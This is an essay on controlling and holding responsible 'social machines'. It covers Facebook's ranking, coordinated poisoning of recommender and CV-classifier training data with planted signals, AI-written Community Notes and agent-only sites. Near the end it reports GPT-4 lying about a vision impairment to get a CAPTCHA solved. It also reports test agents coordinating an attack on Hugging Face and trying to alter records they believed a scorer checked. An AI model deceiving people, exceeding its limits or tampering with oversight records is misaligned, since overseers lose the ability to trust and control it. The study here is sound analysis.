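Suppose that 12 different disturbances can hit a system and that its controller has 3 possible responses. Using the same response for two different disturbances always leads to two different outcomes. The controller has to use at least one response for 4 or more disturbances, so there will be at least 4 different outcomes. In general, with *D* disturbances and *R* responses, there will be at least *D*/*R* outcomes. To get the same outcome every time, the controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

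Facebook ran into something like this when it used the same rules around the world. According to an internal note that Metz describes, people in Myanmar take a "haha" reaction to a serious post as an insult, so one worldwide weight for "haha" rewarded friendly jokes in some places and mockery in others. In India, the new formula reduced the number of daily Facebook users on Android phones, and the company's researchers thought that showing more recommended videos could make up for this. By the end of September 2018, Facebook had identified 11 countries where it used a different mix of social interactions and video, which gave it more responses in Ashby's sense.

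A company with thousands of engineers may be able to control a platform with billions of users. The law of requisite variety counts only differences that matter for the outcome the controller cares about, so an operator who wants hostile posts to make up less than 5% of what people see doesn't need a separate response to every insult. The operator can also reduce the variety of the disturbances by limiting what participants can do, as a ballot paper does. The engineers don't have to respond to each person themselves, because the recommender picks different posts for different people.

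The law also gives only a necessary condition for control. Facebook's software could take more than 10,000 signals into account, according to Merrill and Oremus, but being able to adjust that many signals doesn't help an operator who doesn't know which one to change.

### Stopping, constraining, steering and predicting

The easiest way for an operator to control the system is to stop it. Google closed its social network Google+ to ordinary users in 2019, and their collective behaviour could not keep it running. The cost usually prevents operators from doing this. Closing a service or switching off its ranking also doesn't undo its earlier effects, such as the accounts that X's ranked feed had led people to follow.

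Constraining the system means ruling out some of what it could do while letting it run. After the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook limited the weight of live videos to 60. Weights as high as 600 had helped some low-quality videos spread extremely fast. A limit like this works without anyone having to predict which videos would go viral.

Constraints can fail if they don't fit the rest of the software. When Facebook's systems judged a post to be harmful, they could cut its ranking score in half. The average post had a score of a few hundred, so halving the score normally pushed a post well down the feed. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts had reached as much as a billion. Even with half that score, such a post stayed at the top. This was an ordinary loss of control that a maximum score would have prevented.

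Steering the system is harder, but the angry reaction shows that an operator can do it, at least on average and after some mistakes. The operator has to keep checking the results, because a rule that works at first may stop working as participants and the rest of the software adapt. By early 2019 Facebook's ranking team had concluded that rewarding meaningful social interactions no longer effectively got people to visit more often. Steering also requires a decent measure of what the operator wants, and while angry clicks are easy to count, nobody has a good count of meaningful conversations.

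Operators often cannot predict in detail what a social machine will do, and the Music Lab experiment suggests that better data would help only up to a point. An operator can make a song a hit by putting it at the top of everyone's page, but then the operator, rather than the system, has chosen the song. Much of the time, operators don't need to predict such details. A water company, for example, keeps the pressure steady without knowing when any particular household will turn on a tap.

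Cristianini and colleagues chose the example of false news, which involves both steering and prediction. Facebook can't know which false story will spread widely tomorrow. But in the spring of 2020 it had a way to reduce the spread of false stories about health and civic matters, and used it. At least in this case, Facebook could steer the system it was running.

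## What participants can change by acting together

Operators can steer their platforms at least some of the time, but Cristianini and colleagues write that participants have no more control over the whole system than cogs have over a machine. For a single person this is nearly true. If Dana stops watching bicycle videos, her own home page changes, but hardly anyone else's does, because the software learns from so many other people.

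In their earlier draft, Cristianini and colleagues also use game theory to argue that individual users cannot change the goal of such a system. They identify this goal with a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody can do better by changing their own behaviour if everyone else's stays the same.

This doesn't follow for people who change together. In the ESP game, typing "dog" for a picture of a dog is an equilibrium, but so is typing an agreed word that has nothing to do with the picture. The players would score far more in the second equilibrium, but they can only reach it by switching together.

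### Altering data by a shared rule

YouTube's viewers supply the data that its software learns from. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, studied what people can achieve by altering such data together. In their model, a company trains software on data from a large population. A fraction of the people, *α*, agree on a rule for changing their own data, and the company trains on the mixture of changed and unchanged data. The researchers ask how large *α* must be for the group to get the result it wants.

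Suppose a platform for freelancers has 100,000 CVs, from which its software learns to recognise web developers. A group of 1,000 freelancers adds an unusual dash to their CVs and labels themselves web developers. The same dash happens to appear in 99 (0.1%) of the other 99,000 CVs. The data then contains 1,000 CVs that link the dash to web development and at most 99 that link it to something else. In the worst case, each of those 99 closely resembles one of the group's CVs and cancels it out. The software still learns the link from the other 901, so if the dash is added to a random CV, the software labels it a web developer's at least 90.1% of the time.

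*Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of research on predictions that influence what they predict, gives the general formula for software that learns perfectly from its data:

*S*(*α*) ≥ 1 − ((1 − *α*)/*α*) × *ξ*

*S*(*α*) is the probability that adding the signal to a random CV produces the label the group wants, and *ξ* is the share of ordinary CVs that already contain the signal. In the example, *α* is 0.01 and *ξ* is 0.001, so the formula gives 1 − 99 × 0.001 = 0.901. A small group needs a signal that hardly anyone else uses, because if 5% of ordinary CVs contained the dash, the formula would guarantee nothing.

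Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 real CVs from a freelancing platform, using a small language model that tagged each CV with up to ten IT skills. They trained the model more than 2,000 times. When the group could change both the text and the labels, it reliably controlled the tags with less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 CVs.

People can't always choose their own labels. In a second test, the group added the dash only to CVs that already had the desired label. It needed about 10% of those CVs, or between 1% and 5% of all the data, depending on the skill. Even then, the model usually added the desired skill to its list but didn't consistently rank it first.

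The groups could steer better-trained models more easily. When the researchers stopped the training early, the model hadn't yet learned the pattern the groups had planted. But the researchers made all the changes themselves, and no company was trying to stop them. An engineer who noticed the strange dashes could have removed them with a line of code.

### How 200 playlists can promote a song

Fans of a little-known musician can act together by adding a song to their playlists. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested this in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*. They took 980,000 Spotify playlists and added a new song once to each playlist that the simulated fans controlled. The playlists then served as training data for software that the streaming service Deezer had used to suggest the next songs for a playlist.

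The position of the song mattered a great deal because the software learns which songs tend to follow which. A fan who puts the new song after a hit that appears in 10,000 playlists changes almost nothing, but a fan who puts it after a song that appears in only three supplies a third of the evidence about what follows that song. Nearly half the songs in the data appeared only once, so fans had plenty of rare songs to choose from.

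Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found that when fans placed the song in about 200 playlists (0.02% of the total), after the rarest song in each, the software recommended it for 0.46% of other people's playlists. That is 22.8 times as often as the song appeared in the training data.

| Playlists the fans changed | Recommended, random position | Recommended, after the rarest song |
|---|---|---|
| About 200 | 0% | 0.46% |
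| About 1,000 | 0.34% | 1.6% |
| About 2,000 | 0.86% | 2.1% |

These results assume that the fans know how common every song is. Real fans would have to estimate this, but play counts from Spotify's website worked fairly well. Using those counts, a group that controlled 0.1% of the playlists got about half the full effect, and a group that controlled 1% got over 85%.

The recommendations stayed about as good as before, and no particular artist lost much. This was also an experiment on stored data, without real fans or a company that might respond. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that popular artists could use the method to become even more dominant, as could one person with many playlists.

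### Rival groups and platforms that respond

A group that succeeds alone may fail when another one is active. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) repeated the CV experiment with two groups, each trying to make its own signal produce its own label. In some cases, groups that succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone succeeded only about 25% of the time when both were active. This can happen even when the groups aren't hostile or don't know about each other, because both are changing the same software.

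Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) worked out in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* when groups help or hurt one another. Groups that link the same signal to the same label count as one big group. If they use different signals, each has only its own numbers. Groups of equal size that link the same signal to different labels cancel each other out. In a simulation, four groups of similar size together controlled 40% of the data. The minimum success guaranteed by the theory averaged 97% when they all wanted the same label and fell to nearly zero when each wanted a different one. Few real campaigns will ever control close to 40% of a platform's data, so small groups have even more reason to agree on what they want.

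The platform can respond too. Some training methods protect privacy by limiting how much any one person's data can affect the software, and Battiloro and colleagues cite a finding that these methods can also hinder groups. Other defences harm the platform. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) models an AI search engine whose sources try to manipulate it. When signs of manipulation overlap with signs of quality, penalising manipulation also suppresses quality, so the platform does best to weaken the penalty. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable.

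All these strategies, except the one used by penalised sources, depend on the platform training on the group's data, which it may not do. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't require the platform to retrain anything. Members pool the few queries each can make, use the answers to build a rough copy of the software, and use the copy to find small changes to their own inputs that would get them a better result.

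### Drivers who say no

Workers were coordinating against algorithms before researchers had a theory of it. In 2019, drivers for DoorDash, the largest food delivery service in the United States, began a campaign called #DeclineNow. Participants refused orders that paid less than an agreed minimum, hoping to force the company to offer more.

Suppose ten orders come in at once, each driver can take one, and eight drivers have joined the campaign. If there are 12 drivers in total, the four who haven't joined take four orders, and the company has to raise its offer to get the other six delivered. If there are 20 drivers, the 12 who haven't joined take all ten orders and the campaigners earn nothing. Using a more general model, Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) similarly conclude in *Decline Now* that too many drivers make collective action less effective, and that beyond a certain point they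 reduce the campaigners' earnings faster than everyone else's. They suggest that drivers organise in shifts so that fewer compete at once. Their model shows when such a campaign can work, but not whether #DeclineNow raised pay.

Drivers who stay out may also benefit from higher pay without having refused any work. Hardt and colleagues describe this problem with a simple model based on the economist Mancur Olson's work. Let *S* be the group's success, *c* the cost of joining, and *γ* the share of the benefit that outsiders get anyway. Joining is worthwhile if *S* − *c* > *γS*, or *S* > *c*/(1 − *γ*). If the cost is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, people gain by joining once the group's success is above 0.4. Below that, someone has to persuade or pay them to join. If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, the threshold rises to 2, and because success can't exceed 1, self-interest alone would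 never lead anyone to join.

In 2019 the local television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, regularly switched off their apps at the same time for a minute or two. The software registered a shortage of drivers and raised its prices, and the drivers switched their apps back on to take the better-paid trips. Waiting in the same place made it easier for them to agree on the timing and see who was taking part.

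### Organised votes and fake reviews

On Digg, a news site popular in the 2000s, users voted stories up or "buried" them. In 2010 the website AlterNet reported that a group of conservative users had used a mailing list to coordinate which stories they buried. Influencers on Instagram have formed "engagement pods", whose members agree to like and comment on one another's posts. Companies also pay for fake positive reviews, which Karan and colleagues call shilling.

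These campaigns use much the same techniques as fans reordering their playlists. The main difference is honesty. A fan who adds a song to a real playlist is recommending something they like, and a driver who declines a €3 order doesn't want to deliver it for €3, but a paid reviewer is lying about having enjoyed the product. The software can't easily distinguish these cases, so a method that gives underpaid drivers some bargaining power also helps people who want to make news harder to find.

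### Is it just poor design?

Cristianini and colleagues attribute such hijackings to poor design and think their theory still holds. They note that designers routinely try to prevent hijackings, for instance by matching participants at random, keeping them anonymous, making them compete, or giving each a trust score.

A hijacked system can still be autonomous in the paper's sense. The claim that its participants are cogs is roughly true of each participant but false of them as a group, at least when they have a way to coordinate. Unlike cogs, people can sometimes agree to change direction.

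Poor design also doesn't fully explain why groups can manipulate these systems. In the CV experiment, better-trained software was easier to manipulate, and the playlist experiment used software good enough for Deezer to offer to all its users. Software that learns from people will also learn from people who coordinate, unless its designers make it learn less. Good design can make manipulation harder, as it did in the ESP game, but treating every successful manipulation as proof of poor design makes the explanation circular.

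### Changing an output or changing the goal

Still, most of these groups changed very little. The fans got one song recommended more often, and the freelancers got one label. The software kept predicting which songs people would add and which skills they had, and the groups succeeded because it did this reliably. The airport drivers also relied on the software to keep raising prices whenever cars were scarce.

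Removing something the software has learned from everybody is much harder than adding something new. Battiloro and colleagues point out that a group planting a rare signal faces almost no conflicting data, while a group trying to erase an existing association has to outweigh the data from everyone else. If 20,000 ordinary CVs link "Python" to software development, 1,000 freelancers won't break the link. This is probably why small groups can add something odd to a recommender's output but can't stop it from favouring whatever keeps people watching.

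In theory, a large group could do more. Hardt and colleagues prove that a group that can supply suitable data can make the training of some simple kinds of learning software produce any version the group chooses. The worse that version fits everyone else's data, the larger the group has to be. For more complex software, the group might have to adjust its data at every step of the training. A group that managed this could make a recommender behave as if it had a different goal, but the operator's training target would not change. If the group stopped, retraining on ordinary data would restore the old behaviour.

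Participants usually have to pressure the operator to change the target itself. They can withhold their data, which researchers call a data strike, or leave together. FAccT's *Common Ground* (2026), a workshop on how people can resist algorithms, gives the example of academics who moved from X to Bluesky in large numbers. Leaving is hard to coordinate too, because few people want to be the first on an empty site. Wikipedia's editors are in a much stronger position because they can debate and rewrite many of the rules themselves.

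### Keeping participants apart

A platform can weaken collective action by making it hard for people to find one another or agree on a plan, even if it never detects a manipulated vote. Workers on Mechanical Turk often don't know who else is working on the same job. Spotify shows play counts on its website but not through its programming interface, so Baumann and Mendler-Dünner had to write a program to collect them from the pages. A boycott by drivers is also less likely to succeed when a service has more drivers than it needs, whether or not the company intended this when it recruited them.

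A platform can influence whether people act together by choosing whose posts they see. *Platform-Induced Coordination* (2026) models people who want to act together but can't see how the platform makes that choice. In this model, showing them more posts from users who are strongly inclined to act increases collective action, and showing them more from reluctant users reduces it. A company that wanted to discourage a strike could therefore show drivers more posts from colleagues who were happy with their pay, without removing anyone's call to join.

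Workers can get round this by communicating elsewhere. Hardt and colleagues note that some have built their own apps to organise, and the drivers at Reagan National could talk to one another while they waited.

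## What happens when software agents take the places of people

The drivers at Reagan National Airport could push up prices because Uber and Lyft needed drivers. But other drivers could have done the same work, and perhaps machines could have too. Cristianini and colleagues note in their earlier draft that the rest of Uber's system doesn't have to distinguish a human driver from a robot, as long as the car does its job. Anything that can answer the software's requests in the right format can take the driver's place.

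This is true of the interface, but drivers also do things the interface doesn't require. They notice when a passenger is ill, and they sometimes agree with each other to switch off their apps until the price rises. Robot cars would do neither unless programmed to. An operator might miss having drivers who notice ill passengers, but be glad that the cars don't act together to raise prices.

People also supply information about people. Cristianini and colleagues give the example of an email service that decides what is spam partly from how its users treated similar messages. They call participants' judgement and knowledge a central part of such decisions. If many users let software agents sort their mail, the service still receives data in the right format, but the data from those users reflects how the agents classified the messages and doesn't show that no person read them.

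The ESP game, which accepts a label when two strangers agree on it, would accept more wrong labels if two copies of an equally accurate program replaced the strangers. If each person has a one in ten chance of mistaking a husky for a wolf, two strangers who err independently will both make the mistake about once in 100 games. Two copies of a program with the same error rate would always make the mistake together, so they would agree on "wolf" ten times in 100.

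Other participants may care whether software has replaced a person, even if the interface works the same way for both. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment in which people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner or exploit them. Bots were better than human partners at getting people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when the researchers told people that their partner was a bot.

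A program can replace a person fairly safely where only the result counts, but much less safely where the purpose is to find out what people think. Community Notes, a fact-checking scheme on the social network X, has jobs of both kinds.

### How Community Notes chooses what to show

Volunteers on X write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

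To work out who usually disagrees, the software uses matrix factorisation to give each rater a number based on their past ratings, much as a recommender does for tastes. The software is given no information about politics, but the number closely tracks whether a rater leans left or right, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). A note's helpfulness score is the part of its ratings that the raters' viewpoints don't explain.

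Suppose 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate two notes, and "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0:

| Note | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | Simple average | Predicted rating from someone in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Note A would win a majority vote only because most of the raters are on the left, but the software ranks note B higher. The real calculation also adjusts for some raters being more generous than others, and it pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X will show it.

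This rewards agreement, which isn't the same as truth. A correct note that one side refuses to accept stays hidden.

### Programs that write notes

In July 2025 X announced that anyone could build a program to propose notes. Its slogan was "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge", as quoted in The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025). The first such program started in September. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), explains how the scheme works. They run the scheme, so they know it well but aren't neutral.

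A new program must first write 50 trial notes, which software checks for broken links, abuse and signs of opinion. After that, its daily limit depends on how people rate its notes. X calculates a rate by subtracting the number of notes rated not helpful from the number rated helpful and dividing by the total, leaving out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. If a program has 100 notes that count, with 15 rated helpful and 5 not helpful, its rate is 10% and it can submit 50 notes a day. At 20% it can submit 500.

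The largest contributor is X's own program, the Community Writer. It predicts which posts are worth a note, searches the web, drafts several versions and discards those that people seem unlikely to approve. It deletes a note after only three ratings if they are bad enough.

People still decide which posts the programs can write about, by requesting a note on a post or otherwise questioning it, for instance by asking X's chatbot whether it is true. Human ratings also determine which notes appear. But software now does much of the work between these two steps, including choosing which drafts the raters see.

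Within a year, the programs were writing a large share of the notes. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reported in November that one bot had published 1,143 notes since the start of September. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. In June, the Community Writer alone wrote 52%.

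Indicator described power as passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers", but Miller and colleagues' figures suggest that much of it has passed to the operator, X. X's Community Writer has to follow the same rules as everyone else's programs, but X sets those rules.

### Are the programs any good?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether X shows AI-written Community Notes more often than human ones. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers September 2025 to March 2026, when X showed 18.0% of the notes written by AI and 8.9% of those written by people. Li and Bakker ran their own note-writing program for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. X showed 13.1% of the program's notes and 18.0% of the human ones.

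R Street Institute counted every note, which favours the programs because they only get posts that users have already questioned. People can write about any post, including obscure ones that few raters will see. Li and Bakker's comparison removes this advantage but gives people another, since they could start before enough users had flagged a post. On posts that had both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first, and human notes collected more ratings (a median of 51, against 22 for the program's). When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only raters who had judged every note on a post, the program scored 0.21 and the people 0.18. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all tended to rate the program's notes higher, though the difference was smallest on the right.

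The programs are weakest at judging whether a post needs a note. Among raters who found fault with a program's note, 36.6% said it was unnecessary, compared with 25.7% for human notes on the same posts. R Street Institute describes an AI note that responded to a joke by correctly stating the origin of a meme character.

In February 2026 X began having people and its language model, Grok, write notes together. Grok drafts a note, people rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions written up to early May. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and extra context, and rarely adopted people's views on whether a post deserved a note under the scheme's policies. The feedback made the notes more helpful, but X showed these joint notes less often than notes written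 by people or programs alone, largely because too few people took part.

### Whether people still take part

Human volunteers wrote between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month throughout the R Street Institute's study, with no sign that the programs were driving them away. But the study ended before the programs accounted for half of the visible notes. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) had already identified recruiting and retaining authors as weak points.

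Miller and colleagues found that for 42% of the posts with a visible note in June, no person had proposed one. They infer that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. Some of them may instead have been about to write a note when they found that a program had already written one. The data fit both explanations, but only the second would worry anyone who wants people to stay in the habit of checking facts.

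Raters are now scarcer than writers. In R Street Institute's data, about 72% of AI notes and 80% of human notes remained undecided, many because too few people had rated them. Software could rate notes too, and X's filters already predict how people will respond. But a program trained on past ratings can only estimate what people on each side used to accept, so people would still have to be asked in order to find out whether their views had changed.

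### Bots in open-source projects

Volunteers who write free software together often use bots for routine work. For example, when a library that a project depends on has a new version, a bot can propose the update, run the tests and merge it. Like Wikipedia's bots, these programs have names and leave a public record of what they do.

*When Bots Join the Team* (Shi and Gong, 2026) compared 2,991 projects in the two years before and the two years after each adopted its first bot. After adoption, repeated collaboration between the same people was more common, and there were fewer episodes in which contributors kept overwriting one another's work. One might have expected bots to weaken a community, because people who no longer have to sort out routine updates together have fewer reasons to talk.

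The changes clustered around the month the bot arrived, which makes gradual growth an unlikely explanation. But Shi and Gong had no comparison group of similar projects without bots. A project that adopts a bot may be getting organised in other ways at the same time, perhaps because a new maintainer has taken over. Shi and Gong therefore don't claim that the bots caused the improvement.

Shi and Gong also deny that bots and people are interchangeable. The bots in the study followed fixed rules, and they may have helped because, unlike people, they always turned up and always did the same thing. An AI assistant that works unseen on one programmer's computer has no public role. They cite earlier research in which such assistants raised individual output but made projects harder to coordinate. A modern software agent that writes code under its own name falls somewhere between the two, since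 it has a public identity but behaves much less predictably than the bots.

### Software agents that hire people

Software can also take the place of the employer. Programs could already post tasks on Mechanical Turk, but a person usually decided what the job was for. A software agent built on a language model can decide for itself that it needs a person's help.

An early case dates from 2023, when the Alignment Research Center tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out. A researcher carried out the model's actions on the website. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and he solved the test.

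The worker was the part of the system that could have refused, and he asked the right question, but the interface gave him no way to check the answer. When the customer is a software agent, there may also be no person who knows what a task is for.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, exists to let software agents hire people for tasks that software can't do, such as collecting a parcel or attending an event. The number of people registered on such a site is a poor measure of how much work it provides. The number of completed and paid jobs would be a better one, provided someone also checked how many of them software agents had ordered on their own initiative.

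### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site like Reddit, except that only software agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. People set up the agents and can read what they write.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) uses 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments collected from the platform's first eight months. About 185,000 software agents posted or commented in that time. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 soon after the launch, then fell by more than 90%.

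The activity on Moltbook looked human in several ways. A few posts attracted huge discussions while most attracted almost none, and interest in a post faded at about the rate researchers have measured on Twitter. But on Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes, while on Moltbook it gets only about six times as many. Moltbook's discussions also grew wider but not deeper, and even in large ones the longest chain of replies was typically three comments long.

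In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined the site's first days and found little that looked like conversation. A few software agents received much of the attention, and agents that received comments seldom replied.

The resemblance to human sites is weaker evidence of a social life than it may seem. Moltbook's feed can rank posts by votes, and in the Music Lab experiment a ranked list alone made success much more unequal. The language models also learned to write from human text, including many online discussions. Stronger evidence would be that software agents later behave differently because of what others wrote to them. Researchers could test this by hiding other agents' posts from some agents for a month, then comparing what those agents wrote afterwards with what the rest wrote.

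It is also unclear how much of the activity came from software agents acting by themselves. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. The site could not check whether a program was acting independently. Owners also write the instructions their software agents follow, so an agent may post about machine consciousness only because somebody asked it to. But 17,000 people can't have supervised all 20 million comments. People probably chose many of the characters and topics, while the software wrote most of the text.

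### An unplanned message board

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research described a case in which software agents were clearly conversing without people steering them. During a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately set up a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on another company, Hugging Face.

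*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) argues that "message board" is too weak a term, and that the software agents had formed a social network like those people improvise in a disaster. They named themselves and divided up the work, and some came to direct others. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) focuses on how the agents' conventions became binding. The agents developed ways to claim a resource or call for a halt, and later arrivals treated these as rules. One agent promised to risk its own run for the others' benefit, then hesitated. After another agent reminded it of its commitment, it concluded in its written reasoning that it should keep the promise.

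The investigators warned that their analysis relied on automated tools and might overstate the coordination. Some software agents refused to join or challenged the others, and the division of labour sometimes broke down, with one agent overwriting another's work. Several agents independently invented the same conventions, which may reflect their common training more than a shared culture.

Grinbaum thinks the board had "less than corporate agency" because its membership kept changing and it had no unified procedure for making decisions. By List's test for group agents, these features would count heavily against the board being an agent. But a group can have norms without being an agent, just as people waiting for a bus have a norm against pushing in even though the queue has no goals.

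### Old control problems and new ones

The operator of a group of software agents still has to work out how a rule for each participant will affect the whole group. Measurement also remains a problem. Universities changed their behaviour to suit the rankings, and the software agents on the message board changed theirs to suit a check that didn't exist. Simon reports that the agents told one another that the automated scorer would inspect their records for rule-breaking, which it didn't do, and that some tried to alter those records.

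The usual defences against collusion, such as anonymity and random pairing, work less well against software agents, because they assume that participants have to communicate to coordinate. Copies of one model can make the same choice without communicating, as the two ESP players who always see a wolf would. One person can also run 88 accounts, whereas a group of fans has to recruit 200 people with playlists.

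Incentives also work differently for software agents. A low rating worries a driver who has rent to pay, and Community Notes' daily limits can similarly worry the people who build the programs, but a program itself has no income to lose. An operator who wants to influence software agents through rewards may have to find their owners first.

Supervision also becomes harder. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of software agents as "black boxes within black boxes", because it is hard to see both why each agent acts and how their interaction produces the result. It also warns that errors can spread quickly through a closely connected group. Investigators could not read all the text the message board produced, so they gave much of the analysis to other AI systems. According to Grinbaum, these systems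 were sometimes too sympathetic to the agents they were studying.

In other respects an operator has more power over software agents than over people. It can stop them all at once, change their instructions overnight or restart them from the same point. The Music Lab experiment needed thousands of visitors to run the same situation eight times. With software agents, an operator could run a situation hundreds of times before deploying them, although they might behave differently once deployed.

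### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what would happen if software replaced people throughout society. Their argument doesn't require any AI system to rebel or seek power. It goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people control them directly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without people's work and cooperation.
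2. AI will be able to do more and more of this work, and competition will push organisations to use it.
3. As institutions come to need people less, they will have less reason to serve them, and direct controls such as voting will weaken too.
4. These losses reinforce one another, because economic power influences politics and culture, which in turn influence the economy.
5. People could therefore lose their influence gradually and never get it back.

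The first premise is plausible. A government that needs taxes has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. But need isn't the whole explanation, because pensioners and small children receive a lot from institutions that don't depend on their work. One can reply that the institutions need their relatives, and that most workers expect to grow old. Norway is a harder case for the argument, because it remained a democracy after oil made its government much less dependent on ordinary taxes. Its democratic institutions were already strong when the oil arrived, which suggests that good rules can outlast the need that helped to create them.

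People reserve jobs for people more often than the second premise implies. Community Notes lets only people rate notes, and few defendants would accept a jury made up of software. But competition may weaken such rules. If a rival site let software do the rating, it could show its notes within minutes, and X would be under pressure to do the same.

Much depends on the third premise. People would still have votes and property, and they might also have software agents working for them. Someone who can't afford a lawyer could have an agent check every contract. But companies and governments would have agents too, probably better ones. It is hard to know whether people's legal rights would remain effective once they could no longer strike, resign or refuse an order. There is little historical evidence, because no government or economy has yet been able to do without most people's work.

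The fourth premise is incomplete, since institutions also restrain one another, as when a government breaks up a monopoly. The fifth is the most speculative. A gradual change gives people time to notice and respond, although they might not notice until they can no longer respond.

Community Notes offers a very small test. Within a year, programs were writing more than half of the notes shown, as the second premise would predict, but people still decide which notes appear because X's rules give them that decision. If enough raters quit, new notes would stop appearing unless X changed the rules to let software do the rating.

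## Who is responsible for what a social machine does

Suppose an AI-written note on X wrongly claims that a bakery's bread made people ill, and the bakery loses half its customers. A hobbyist built the program that wrote the note, ten volunteers rated it helpful, and X's software showed it to everyone. Nobody meant to harm the bakery, and the hobbyist, the volunteers and X can each blame the others.

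Cristianini and colleagues ask whether the users, designers, participants or the system itself should answer for what a social machine does, but leave the question open. The system itself is the least promising candidate. Community Notes has no money to compensate the baker, and punishing it would make no sense. X could change how Community Notes works, but that is a reason to consider X's responsibility rather than the system's.

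### The argument for a responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" that opens when machines learn from experience and their makers can no longer predict what they will do. For social machines, the argument goes like this:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could control it and foresee it.
2. No participant, engineer or manager has enough control or foresight over what a social machine does as a whole.
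3. Nobody is therefore responsible for what it does.

Cristianini and colleagues support the second premise. They think echo chambers, price inflation and reputation bubbles are difficult or impossible to model in advance. They also quote Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that automation can deprive designers and operators of "an effective understanding" of how a machine reaches its conclusions.

The premise that no one can foresee or control what a social machine does is too strong for operators, who can often steer a platform even when they can't predict the details. The premise that responsibility requires foresight and control is ambiguous. Someone who drives while very tired can't foresee which cyclist they will hit, and controls nothing once they have fallen asleep. They are still responsible, because they knew what tired drivers tend to do and chose to drive. If responsibility requires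 only foreseeing the kind of harm and being able to make it less likely, operators often meet both conditions.

What an operator can foresee also changes over time. Facebook's staff may not have guessed in January 2018 how rewarding comments would affect politics, but by the end of that year they had heard enough warnings that ignorance was no longer much of an excuse. The first time a platform causes a kind of harm that nobody could reasonably have expected, there may be nobody to blame, though it can still be fair to make the company pay.

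### Liability without choosing the outcome

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose, the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm without it, *P*, and the size of the loss, *L*. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose an operator with a million teenage users leaves autoplay on at night. Its own research suggests that this makes one in 10,000 of them seriously ill each year, at a cost of €50,000 per person. That comes to 100 illnesses and €5 million a year. If switching autoplay off at night would cost €2 million in lost advertising, leaving it on is negligent by Hand's formula, even if the operator doesn't know which teenagers will fall ill.

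Winning damages is harder, because a teenager must also show that the operator's carelessness caused her own illness. If 1,000 of the million would have fallen ill anyway, and autoplay raises the number to 1,100, autoplay accounts for about 9% of the cases. A court that asks whether autoplay "more likely than not" caused a particular girl's illness could therefore reject all 1,100 claims, including those of the 100 people autoplay made ill. The claims would fail for lack of evidence about individuals, not because the operator lacked control. Records of what a girl did at night may help supply that evidence. A regulator can also avoid the problem by acting on the risk to everyone.

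A company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. To judge a design, American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, such as an app that stops at eleven and asks whether to go on. It is less clear whether an app counts as a product, and a recommender keeps changing after its release. A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning. That makes it harder for a company to argue that its software learned the harmful behaviour only after release.

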